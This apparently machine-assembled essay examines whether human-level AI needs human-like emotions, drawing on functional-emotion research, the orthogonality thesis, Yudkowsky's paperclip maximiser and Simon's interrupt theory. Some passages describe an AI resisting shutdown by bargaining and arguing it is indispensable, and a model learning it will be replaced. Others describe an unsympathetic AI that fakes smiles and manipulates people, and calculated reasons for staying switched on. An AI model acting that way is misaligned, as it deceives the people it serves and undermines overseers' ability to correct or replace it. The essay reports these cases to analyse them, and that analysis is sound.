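# Must a human-level AI be human-like? Whether general intelligence needs human emotions

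## What the question asks: human-level, human-like and emotion

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do about the full range of intellectual work a capable person can do. This definition covers only the work. It leaves open whether such a machine would have fears, loyalties and grudges like a person's or would calculate without caring about anyone, the two ways people tend to picture it. Researchers in AI, psychology and philosophy disagree about what else such a machine would have to have.

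Suppose an engineering firm runs two AI systems. Both design bridge supports, catch errors in colleagues' calculations and answer clients' awkward questions, and reviewers cannot rank either system's work above the other's. On Monday the firm tells both that it will switch them off on Friday. The first system records the date, hands over its files and continues the current drawing. The second keeps returning to the news. Its work becomes hasty, it asks who made the decision and whether anyone can reverse it, and it starts arguing that the project cannot finish without it.

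Until Monday the two did equally good work, so both are human-level. Only the second is human-like, meaning that its emotions and drives have causes and effects similar to those of people's. Each has an emotional profile, which is the set of emotion-like states it has, what triggers them and how they affect its behaviour. A profile can be human-like in some respects and not others. For example, a system might have something close to curiosity but nothing close to a fear of death.

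Resisting the shutdown would not by itself make the second engineer human-like. A system with no fear at all might obstruct the firm because it calculates that it cannot complete its drawing once it is off. A better sign would be that the news affects its unrelated work. Laboratories already run similar trials. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research on the company's Claude models, describes one in which a model plays an email assistant at a fictional firm and learns from the firm's emails that another AI system is about to replace it.

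### Two words that get mixed up

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) call human-level and human-like intelligence logically independent. A machine may match human performance using methods unlike a person's, or think much as a person does and still perform well below human level. They apply "human-like" to the whole manner of thinking. Emotions and drives are only one part of that, and a machine could be human-like in this part but not in others. For example, a program could reason by methods no person uses and still respond to a threat much as a person does.

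The field has often blurred the two. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) trace this to the beginnings of AI. Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine imitates a person, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented an early problem-solving program as one that "simulates human thought". Nobody knows how much of human psychology a general intelligence needs, they write, and researchers seldom address the question directly. They expect that a machine with human-like psychology would probably fear death, which would put it with the second engineer.

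The phrase "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so widely in schooling, culture and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises this objection to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym for human-level AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) stipulates a standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That is precise enough here, since whether a human-level AI must be human-like does not depend on exactly where the line falls.

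Whether a human-level AI must be human-like depends on whether "human-level" refers only to performance. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current systems qualify, judging them by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, as people judge one another. In the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article by the philosophy site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. On Maudlin's view, people credit others with intelligence because they have good reason to think that others reach their answers in a similar way. Taken far enough, this view makes some human-likeness part of the meaning of "human-level", so that a human-level machine must resemble people by definition.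 If performance is the only standard, whether such a machine must resemble people remains an open question.

### The parts of an emotion

"Emotion" covers several things that usually happen together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear to separate six of them. The right-hand column below adds what might correspond to each in the second engineer.

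| Part | The hiker's fear | A possible counterpart in the second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Judging the bear dangerous | Rating the shutdown as harmful and out of its control |
| Attention and priorities | Fixing on the bear | The notice crowds out the drawing |
| Readiness to act | A tendency to flee | A leaning towards delay and bargaining |
| Bodily arousal | Faster heartbeat, higher blood pressure | None, unless it has a body to regulate |
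| Expression | Raised eyelids, dropped jaw | Anxious wording in its messages |
| Feeling | Unpleasant | Unknown |

Appraisal is the evaluation that determines whether an emotion follows and which one. According to the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), it covers whether a situation is new, whether it bears on one's concerns, whether one can control it and who caused it. People can appraise the same event differently, so it can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent. The second engineer would probably have felt something closer to anger if a careless manager had seemed to blame, or closer to hope if the decision had still seemed open.

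Even in people, the parts of an emotion do not always occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regret has no typical facial expression, sadness may bring no strong urge to act, and a person can have an unconscious fear of failing in life. The parts are even easier to separate in machines, because an engineer can build one and leave out the rest. A program that monitors servers appraises, in a limited sense, when it rates a failing disk as urgent and moves it to the front of the queue. A scripted chatbot can print an apology without any of the other parts of an emotion. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to give machines emotions, lists prototypes on a humanoid robot called iCub that have a kind of battery "anxiety", a signal that biases the robot's choice of action. It also lists a separate early prototype in which appraisals shift attention or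 strategy. The survey listed a general-purpose system that joins appraisal, memory, planning, expression and learning in one loop as "absent".

Some emotions seem to need a particular component, such as a bodily reaction. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) distinguishes pairs of similar emotions by the one feature that separates them. Visceral disgust differs from moral disapproval because it includes a bodily reaction of rejection. Fear responds to a present, identified threat, whereas anxiety concerns something vague and still to come. A system without a body could plausibly have counterparts of moral disapproval, fear and anxiety, but not of visceral disgust.

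Theorists have never agreed on which parts an emotion must have. William James held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. On that view, neither engineer has emotions unless it has a body and feels changes in it. Other theorists define emotions as evaluations or as motives, and machines could meet those definitions much more easily. Much of the argument over whether AI "has emotions" is therefore about what the word means. It is more useful to ask which parts of emotion a system has and what they do.

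Whether a machine consciously feels anything is a separate question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness from Google DeepMind and several universities, follows the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Joseph LeDoux in using "emotion" for the mechanism and "feeling" for the conscious experience of it. What a system can do and what drives it to act are questions about the mechanism.

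### Functional emotion

A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour much as an emotion would. The term doesn't imply that anyone feels it. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler (2018) propose that scientists identify emotions by their causes and effects and set feeling aside for now, much as researchers on vision and memory do. On their view, a robot with very different hardware could have the same emotion if the pattern of causes and effects were the same.

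Their account also distinguishes emotions from mere reactions by placing emotions between reflexes and deliberate behaviour. Many different situations can trigger the same emotional state, and that state can lead to many different actions. Fear, for example, motivates an animal to get away from a predator, but other processes determine the route. If the second engineer only printed a stock sentence of regret whenever a message contained the words "switch off", that would be closer to a reflex. It would have a functional emotion if one internal state arose both when a deadline slipped and when a client threatened to sue, and each time made its work hastier and shortcuts more likely. Knowing about that state would help the firm predict what the system will do in untested situations.

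Adolphs (2016), in *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, warns against confusing an emotion with the concept of it, such as the knowledge that lets people think and talk about fear. A novelist in a good mood can write a terrified character. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learns from human writing and needs the concept of fear to continue a ghost story, but having the concept does not make the model afraid. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour in a Claude model that is patterned on that of emotional people and that the model's internal emotion concepts help to cause. They add that the mechanism may work quite differently from human emotion. Goldenberg and Gross think such functional emotions fall short of emotion, which on their view must both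 interpret a situation and reorganise the processing that follows.

The most important experiments are interventions, in which researchers alter the internal state and see whether behaviour changes. Zare points out that such evidence can establish what a state does but leaves open whether the system feels it and whether the system has any lasting character. For example, a single anxious episode in one conversation does not show that the system has an anxious temperament.

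### Understanding a mind and caring about it

Among human emotions, sympathy matters most to how a powerful machine would treat people, and everyday speech runs it together with the ability to understand others. The January 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds* pulls them apart. Empathetic simulation is working out what another mind feels or will do by imagining oneself in its place. Sympathy is being moved by the other's state, so that their pain is bad for you and their joy is good for you. ("Empathy" can mean either in ordinary use, and psychologists sometimes call the second "affective empathy".)

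A fraudster who picks the right moment to call a lonely pensioner may simulate the victim very well but have no reason to stop when the victim suffers. At the firm, either engineer might work out that the manager wrote the shutdown notice reluctantly and would welcome an easy handover. One system could use that to spare the manager distress, and another to extract a delay. A test of social understanding would not tell them apart, because their predictions would be equally good.

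Predicting what people will do does not always require simulating their minds. An insurer can forecast how many drivers will crash next year without imagining what it is like to be any of them. A machine might understand people in a similar way, without using its own mind as a model of theirs, as humans do with each other.

### Three different claims

People who argue about emotion and AI often confuse three claims. The necessity claim is that nothing can reach human-level intelligence without emotions like ours. The possibility claim is that a human-level mind without them could exist. The forecast is that the first human-level AI will lack such emotions.

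The necessity claim and the possibility claim contradict each other, so exactly one of them is true. If the forecast is right, so is the possibility claim. But the possibility claim could be right even if the forecast is wrong, just as electric cars were possible throughout the twentieth century even though almost everybody drove on petrol.

One clear counterexample would disprove the necessity claim. Its supporters need to show that emotions do some job that intelligence requires and that nothing else could do. People with impaired emotions are relevant because their judgement may or may not be impaired too. Such cases can show what a human brain relies on, but not that every other design would rely on it. The strength of the claim also matters. Chandaria and colleagues tentatively suggest that any flexible system needs some quick way to assess a situation, gauge the stakes and change strategy.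 A machine could meet that requirement without having anything like guilt, boredom or sympathy.

A coherent design for a mind that could choose and learn well without human emotions would be evidence that human-level AI is possible without them. A working system would be stronger evidence, but only if researchers looked inside it. Its prose alone wouldn't be enough, because a system can write calmly while an emotion-like state drives its behaviour, or write as if distressed without being in any such state.

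The forecast depends on which methods developers use, what internal states those methods produce, and what customers will pay for. Evidence for it can become outdated within a year or two. Finding emotion-like states in a current language model is directly relevant to the forecast but much less relevant to the necessity claim, since the model might have them only because it learned from text about people.

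That possibility comes from the way developers train these models. In pretraining, a network learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of mostly human-written text. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so some internal grasp of emotion helps with prediction, as Sofroniew and colleagues note. In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant or agent with a specified character, and in situations their instructions don't cover, the model may draw on what it learned about human behaviour. Post-training commonly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a rule called the reward function scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function need not include anything about emotion. If it rewards passing software tests, training favours whatever internal states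 help the model pass them, whether or not a person would recognise those states.

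## The argument that intelligence does not need human emotions

The case that intelligence does not need human emotions starts with how those emotions evolved. They arose in one kind of animal, which had to find food, avoid injury, raise children and live among others who remembered how it had treated them. A machine won't have some of these problems and might solve others differently. If other mechanisms can serve the functions that fear, curiosity and sympathy serve in people, a machine can reach human-level intelligence without those emotions.

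Disgust shows how closely an emotion can fit the body it evolved in. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, traces it to the nausea and gagging that keep people from swallowing toxins. The roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks had planned to give their social robot Kismet an "artificial disgust" to signal that it rejected a stimulus. Moss objects that a robot with no digestive system has disgust in name only. A robot that clears up animal waste has to approach it, and an urge to withdraw would interfere with its work.

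### The space of possible minds

Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, proposed that researchers explore the many differences among animals, people and machines instead of looking for one line between things with minds and things without. On this view, a mind can have some human abilities and lack others, so it isn't obvious that a mind that can plan must also be able to get bored. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, also includes alien minds and minds that could have evolved but never did in the space of possible minds.

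The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea further in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). Yudkowsky drew all of humanity as a tiny dot inside a huge sphere, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another, and wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Even if we count only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them. The claim "all minds do X" therefore has up to that many chances to be false, and "at least one mind does X" has up to that many chances to be true.

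The number of possible minds does not show that general intelligence can exist without human emotions. If general intelligence did require something like fear, every mind without it would fall short, however many such minds there were. There are also countless possible bridges, but none of them stays up unless something carries its weight. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, warns that the same argument is "exceptionally generic", since it would work equally well for any property of a mind. The range of possible minds does weaken one argument that emotions are necessary, which is that every intelligent being anyone has met has had them, since all of those beings evolved on one planet.

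### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An artificial mind could be brilliant at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

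The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine that started with no concern for people would not acquire any just by learning more about them. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become very intelligent without ever forming them.

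Besides supplying goals, emotions direct attention and prepare a person to act. A machine whose only goal was to count sand might still panic when the tide came in. So the orthogonality thesis shows at most that a machine need not care about the things people care about. To show that it needs no emotions at all, one must also show that calculation can direct its attention and prepare it to act.

The Arbital article applies that step to curiosity. A machine that wants only paperclips has no interest in electromagnetism for its own sake, but if studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, a capable enough machine can work that out and will study it. Any benefit that curiosity would bring the machine is therefore a reason to investigate that it could act on without being curious.

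### Predicting people without feeling for them

Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) makes a similar case about sympathy, beginning with how people predict one another. A brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch in a lifetime. But people can predict someone else by putting their own, similar brain into a similar state and seeing what follows. This is empathetic simulation, and by itself it yields only predictions.

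In Yudkowsky's account, sympathy grew out of this mirroring, perhaps first between mothers and their children. A mother who winces when her child winces will help with hunger, cold and splinters without a separate instinct for each. Evolution might instead have given her an abstract wish for the child to get whatever it wants, but her brain would then have needed a definition of wanting, and the mirroring already existed. The same response later extended to allies. Vampire bats do each other one specific favour, giving blood, whereas a human who hurts when friends hurt avoids many different ways of angering them and so keeps more of them. Yudkowsky thinks the most formidable human is often the one who can call on the most friends.

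A machine could predict people without mirroring or sympathy. A person in a dark room can't use the visual part of the brain for hearing, but a computer can easily move its resources from one job to another. An AI could therefore predict someone by building a separate model of that person, using different algorithms from its own if those worked better, without putting itself in the same state. It would know that the person was in pain without feeling pain itself.

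Yudkowsky's example is a machine that wants only paperclips and is still too weak to get everything it wants. It works out what makes people like it and does that, and it may fake a smile if that helps. It treats people like a machine with levers, some of which produce coins and others a bullet. It also isn't happy when it makes a paperclip. Yudkowsky ties happiness to reinforcement learning, whereas the paperclip machine just picks the action it expects to produce the most paperclips.

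Parts of this argument are guesswork. The essay relies on mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, and Moss notes that scientists do not fully understand how empathy works in the brain. But the conclusion requires only that one system can predict another without copying its state, as an insurer does when it forecasts crashes, so it does not depend on the claims about mirror neurons or evolutionary history. The assumption that the machine keeps its model of other minds separate from its own workings is harder to accept. A designer could build it that way, but a trained network might use the same circuits for both, and sympathy could then appear as a by-product of learning.

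### A promise kept by calculation

The paperclip machine is an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by probability, score highest on its goal. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. Σ means adding up the results for all outcomes. The agent computes this sum for every available action and takes the one with the highest total.

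Suppose such a machine runs a factory and has promised to buy this year's wire from a supplier called Rosa. A rival then offers the same wire for less. The score is the number of paperclips, in thousands. Keeping the promise yields 100 this year and breaking it yields 150. Future trade with Rosa is worth another 200. The numbers are invented.

| Choice | Score if Rosa keeps trading | Score if Rosa stops | Chance that she stops | Expected utility |
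|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 300 | 100 | 5% | 290 |
| Break it, if Rosa holds grudges | 350 | 150 | 60% | 230 |
| Break it, if Rosa is forgiving | 350 | 150 | 10% | 330 |

If Rosa holds grudges, breaking the promise has an expected value of 0.4 × 350 + 0.6 × 150 = 230, against 290 for keeping it, so the machine keeps its promise. Rosa's anger determines the choice, but the machine doesn't dread it. The anger enters the calculation only as a 60% chance, a fact about the world like the price of wire.

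If Rosa is forgiving, the machine breaks the promise, as it does whenever the chance of losing her is below 30%. If the machine expected never to deal with her again, it would break the promise whatever her temper, because it would only be comparing 150 with 100. A person who felt guilty about letting Rosa down would feel that way even if she forgave them. If the guilt counted for more than 40,000 paperclips, the person would keep the promise to the forgiving Rosa as well.

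The same calculation can take the place of curiosity. Suppose the machine doesn't know whether Rosa is forgiving or holds grudges, and thinks the two equally likely. Breaking the promise would yield 280,000 paperclips on average and keeping it would yield 290,000, so the machine keeps it. If it could find out first, it would keep its promise to a grudge-holder for 290,000 and break it with a forgiving Rosa for 330,000, which averages 310,000. Knowing her temper is therefore worth 20,000 paperclips, and the machine would spend up to that much to learn about her, which Rosa might take as a sign of interest in her.

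An agent without feelings need not stay this untrustworthy. Bostrom points out that an agent nobody trusts will miss good deals, so it may choose to make keeping promises a final goal and let others check that it has done so. Yudkowsky thinks that aliens without sympathy might keep treaties out of "calculated fear of reprisal", where the "fear" is just the probability of reprisal multiplied by the loss it would bring. A similar calculation can give a machine a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear being switched off.

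### Chess without passion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied this reasoning to real AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of machines far more capable than people. On a page of its online supplement titled *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they answer "Probably not." In their view, even a system that excels at imitating people need not resemble them inside. They advise predicting a strong chess program's next move by asking which move is most likely to win, rather than by picturing a human opponent. Similarly, they expect powerful AI to behave as though it wants things, because that behavior helps it succeed.

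A page in the supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, uses Garry Kasparov's matches against IBM's Deep Blue as an example. In 1989 Kasparov called the idea of a computer becoming world chess champion ridiculous and said that machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn in what he described as "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the next one a year later. Deep Blue found its moves by searching through a vast number of positions. Its programmers understood all of its code, and none of it encoded a love of chess. A rising human player who lost all desire to win would play much worse, but Deep Blue could play well without that desire because its play had never depended on it.

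Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Kasparov had a point about intuition. Today's best chess programs combine search with neural networks that quickly evaluate positions, and they play worse without those networks. So a machine may benefit from a counterpart to some human faculty without needing the human version.

But chess is a narrow test, with fixed rules, few legal moves and clear results. Deep Blue showed that world-class chess doesn't require passion, but it couldn't do other kinds of work, such as answering a client's letter.

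Yudkowsky and Soares warn just as firmly against the opposite error, which they call mechanomorphism: assuming that an AI must be rigid, cold and unimaginative like a stereotypical machine. Kasparov made this mistake in 1989. The premise they attribute to *The Matrix* combines both mistakes, since its machines are unfeeling yet disgusted by human emotion. An AI without human emotions could understand what its operators meant and still not care. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the prediction that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, even though it would support their own warnings. They expect AIs to be indifferent instead, which they think could kill everyone.

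### Minds without an animal's history

Others doubt that "wanting" is the right word. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow responded to the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), where he questioned whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, gives an evolutionary reason for similar doubts. Natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, so an animal's mental abilities had to serve a creature that survived long enough to breed. AI training instead favours whatever improves performance on the tasks, and the system's own survival does not count towards the score.

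Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, such as dogs for work and company and cattle for docility. That kind of selection favours traits that are useful and pleasing to people. Drexler expects it to produce systems that by default apply their intelligence when asked and have no projects of their own.

But dogs are very emotional animals. Breeders started with wolves, which already had fears and attachments, and reshaped those emotions. Language models also start from something that already exists, human writing. Drexler accepts that they learn from it how people who want to survive and gain power think, and that they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's basic drives. Even so, a machine may end up behaving like an evolved creature without having evolved.

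In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drexler adds that models of rational agents are themselves anthropomorphic, because theorists invented them as idealised descriptions of human actors. That criticism applies to Yudkowsky's paperclip machine as much as to a robot that fears death. Drexler writes that AI systems "could be, yet aren't constrained to be, like us". A human-level AI might have neither human emotions nor a single overriding goal.

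Moss agrees that robots without genes and bodies will have nothing like human emotion, but is more pessimistic about what they will be able to do. Emotions narrow down a person's options. Without them, Moss expects, a robot would have too many possibilities to consider when deciding whether food that has fallen on the floor is still fit to eat, or how to weigh a child's fun against the risk of a fall. Moss thinks robots would make useful experts but would fail any meaningful Turing test. Chatbots now easily discuss whether to eat dropped food, so Moss underestimated what machines could do, at least in conversation. But chatbots learned about the subject from people who feel disgust, so it is unclear whether they manage without emotion or rely on the results of human emotion.

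### Would a very intelligent machine come to see moral reasons?

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a clever enough machine would realise that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung (2024) examines two versions of this objection in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, both about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more intelligent than people.

One version holds that moral thinking is part of general intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence could too. Peter Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as a sign that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail wanting to act on it. A paperclip maximiser might write the best ethics papers in the world and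 still want only to make paperclips. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already had. Changing would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would have no motive to do so.

People revise their goals, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to breathe, which nobody gives up through reasoning. He also thinks that in many AI systems, training sets the goals by a process separate from the system's reasoning, which may not be so for people.

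The other version comes from Olle Häggström and combines three philosophical views: that there are objective moral truths, that they are knowable, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. On these views, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and so would act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths and about 41% towards the link between judgement and motive.

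Dung answers that the link concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a philosopher who believes in the link can say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That would correct how people describe the machine without changing its behaviour, which Dung says "is not comforting."

These replies work best for an agent whose final goal is already settled. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that developers can't write values directly into an AI, so nobody should assume it will have built-in desires that no insight can override. That is a fair point about trained systems, since reflection might well change a system's goals if they are muddled, but it doesn't follow that reflection would make them moral.

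Even if the objectors were entirely right, they would not have proved that general intelligence needs human emotions. A machine could keep its promise to Rosa because it judged that it ought to, without guilt or concern for her feelings. The objectors would also have to show that nothing can have moral motives without human emotions.

### Possible does not mean likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another post on the same forum, argues that many readers have taken the orthogonality thesis to claim much more than it does. Bostrom's arguments support the view that almost any motive could accompany high intelligence. The claim that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other in practice, as though each new AI drew its motives at random from an enormous range, is much stronger. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 people chose an answer close to that stronger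 claim, although most respondents to a reworded version chose the answer that claimed only possibility. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a logically possible combination need not be easy to build.

Developers mostly want systems that get on with people, and they build them with the methods and data they have rather than picking minds at random. The post lists this among several reasons why intelligent machines might tend towards human-compatible motives. Another is that copying evolved brains might be the most practical route. The post does not estimate how likely any of these reasons is to hold.

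Bostrom predicted in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This may be true if engineers write the goal in by hand, but language models came later and their developers don't work that way. Bostrom also noted that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. A model trained on human writing has far more human material in it than the sand counter does, though it isn't a copy of a brain.

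Yudkowsky and Soares's "probably not" is also a forecast, and the size of the space of possible minds isn't enough to support it. It must also be likely that training on human text produces human-like output without human-like workings. Deep Blue isn't evidence for this, because nobody trained it to imitate people.

### From ideal agents to learned ones

Nobody can build a perfect expected-utility maximiser for the real world. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and checking a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. Theorists can, however, write a formula for an agent that pursues any given goal with unlimited computing power. Arbital uses these formulas to dispute claims about what every possible mind must want, and argues that there is no apparent reason why workable approximations should exist for agents with kind goals but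 not for paperclip maximisers. This seems right about goals but less clearly right about emotions, because an agent with limited time has to choose what to notice and when to stop thinking, and emotions help people do both.

Current language models can learn something like the ideal rule. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold on to their stated beliefs and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The models became substantially more coherent, and in many cases this improvement carried over to subjects and phrasings that were not in the training data. Some also learned to recognise when they lacked the information to justify any action.

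An AI system can still have accurate information and fail to use it when it acts. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds described in text, and estimated the models' beliefs about their surroundings and the value they assigned to each move. The models often represented this information more reliably than they acted on it.

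Making models larger doesn't always close such gaps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measured how far models' errors were incoherent, meaning that they varied between attempts instead of being wrong in the same way each time. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. So today's systems approximate the theory's calculating agent unevenly. That doesn't make them emotional, since a machine can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to emotion.

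*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that decision theory simply assumes knowledge and values are separate. In evolved creatures the two developed together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which covers designs that evolution never produced, but any learner needs something to determine what is worth learning. Dung leaves a related question open. Developers can train a system to maximize almost any video-game score, even one that rewards driving in circles, but nobody knows whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce the full range of real-world skills. If only some rewards can, general ability would limit which goals a machine could end up with.

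## The argument that any intelligent agent needs something like emotion

Since the 1960s, several researchers have argued that any intelligent agent with limited time to think needs something that serves the function of human emotions. Some think this need be little more than an alarm mechanism, while others think emotion must be involved in everything an intelligent machine does.

Imagine a robot alone on a distant planet. Its goals are to drill rock cores, photograph a cliff, send its data to an orbiter and get back to its charging station before the battery runs out. Signals from Earth arrive too late for anyone there to take over in an emergency. The robot starts on a core, an hour's work, with its battery at 60%. Drilling uses half a percentage point a minute. After ten minutes, with 55% left, a battery cell fails, and from then on the robot loses a full point every minute whatever it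 does. The drive to the station takes 25 minutes. (All the numbers are invented.)

### An alarm that can break in

The classic version of the argument comes from Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first problem-solving programs. His *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) describes the human nervous system as a processor that handles one thing at a time for a creature with many needs, in a world of unpredictable threats and opportunities. It argues that such a processor needs two mechanisms. One ends work on a goal so that no single goal takes over, and the other interrupts current activity when something urgent comes up. Simon thought the second had the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

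The robot needs both a way to give up on a task and a way to interrupt one. Without the first, it might keep drilling for a perfect core until nightfall. A person would get bored and stop, and a time limit could do the same job for the robot. The second matters when the cell fails. If the robot checks its battery only between jobs, it finishes the core with 5% left and runs out of power 20 minutes short of the station. If the fault can interrupt the drilling, the robot can leave at once and arrive with 30%.

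Checking everything more often would be a poor substitute for a simple monitor that interrupts the robot when a reading looks wrong. If a full review of the robot's goals takes five minutes, doing one after every ten minutes of work would use up a third of its time. The monitor watches only a few readings, so it would take almost no time. It could also interrupt for good news, such as a glint of ice at the edge of the camera's view.

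Modern computers can do several things at once, unlike the processor Simon described. A robot could plan a route, watch its battery and sort photographs at the same time. But it has only one set of wheels and can't drill while driving, so it still needs a way to stop drilling when it has to move.

It is less clear that the alarm counts as an emotion. A laptop that saves its owner's work and shuts down at 3% charge has such an interrupt, and nobody thinks it is afraid. By Adolphs and Andler's standard, the laptop's fixed cut-off is close to a reflex. The robot's alarm would be closer to fear if a failing cell, a dust storm or a crumbling slope could each trigger the same internal state, and if that state could lead the robot to drive home, take shelter or call the orbiter.

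Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) gave the interrupt more structure. They treated emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts among several goals, and linked different emotions to different sequences of action. A robot built this way might have separate alarms for low power, tilting and cold, each with its own emergency routine. These alarms would work rather like human emotions, though none would be the same as a human emotion.

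### Motives that get in each other's way

A designer could build Simon's interrupt into an agent on purpose. Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued in *Why robots will have emotions* that emotional states would also arise without anyone designing them, from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. They thought that when an event fulfils or violates one of an agent's motives, or the agent imagines such an event, this can disturb processes that its other motives have started.

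Suppose the robot leaves for home as soon as the cell fails. Its designers built it to consider drilling whenever it sees a promising rock, and it passes 30 of them on the way. It stops for 20 seconds to reject each one, which adds ten minutes to the drive, so it arrives with 20% of its charge instead of 30%. The distraction comes from putting two useful features, checking rocks and returning home, into the same machine, though nobody programmed the robot to be distracted.

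The designers could make the robot ignore rocks in an emergency, but a filter strong enough to stop it from noticing any rock might also stop it from noticing the first signs of a landslide. In an unpredictable world, no filter can let through everything that matters and block everything else, so some motives will interrupt at the wrong moment.

All this assumes an agent with several motives that don't serve one overall purpose. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) says that people have many independent motives, so no single top-level goal can explain their behaviour, and that they have limited resources for dealing with those motives. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine has only one goal, and if its calculations took no time, nothing could distract it. A real paperclip machine would have to divide its goal into many smaller jobs, so it might have some of the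 robot's trouble.

In *Emotions*, a post to an internet newsgroup, Sloman (1990) wrote that the mechanisms such agents require are "incidentally" capable of generating emotional states. He added that an agent would need further mechanisms for monitoring itself to feel an emotion, and a physiology like ours, or a simulation of one, to have the full human range, including nausea and being startled. But he thought that an almost bodiless intelligence with the right design could look forward with excitement to a mathematical discovery and be disappointed when the attempt failed.

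### Deciding quickly

Once the alarm has stopped the drill, the robot still has to decide what to do. *Emotions: from brain to robot* (Arbib and Fellous, 2004) describes a way to shorten that decision. The agent first picks a mode, meaning a broad group of strategies, and then chooses one of them. A cat, for example, decides to flee before it decides whether to take its mouse along or which tree to climb. In a robot, each function would have an urgency level, and circumstances would raise some levels and lower others until one mode became dominant.

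Suppose the robot would need 40 minutes to compare every possible plan, but only three minutes to choose the mode "get to safety" and then pick a route.

| Robot | What it does after the cell fails | Charge when it sets off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interrupt | Finishes the core | 5% | Stops 20 minutes short |
| Interrupt, then full planning | Compares every plan | 15% | Stops 10 minutes short |
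| Interrupt, then a quick choice of mode | Picks "get to safety", then a route | 52% | Arrives with 27% |

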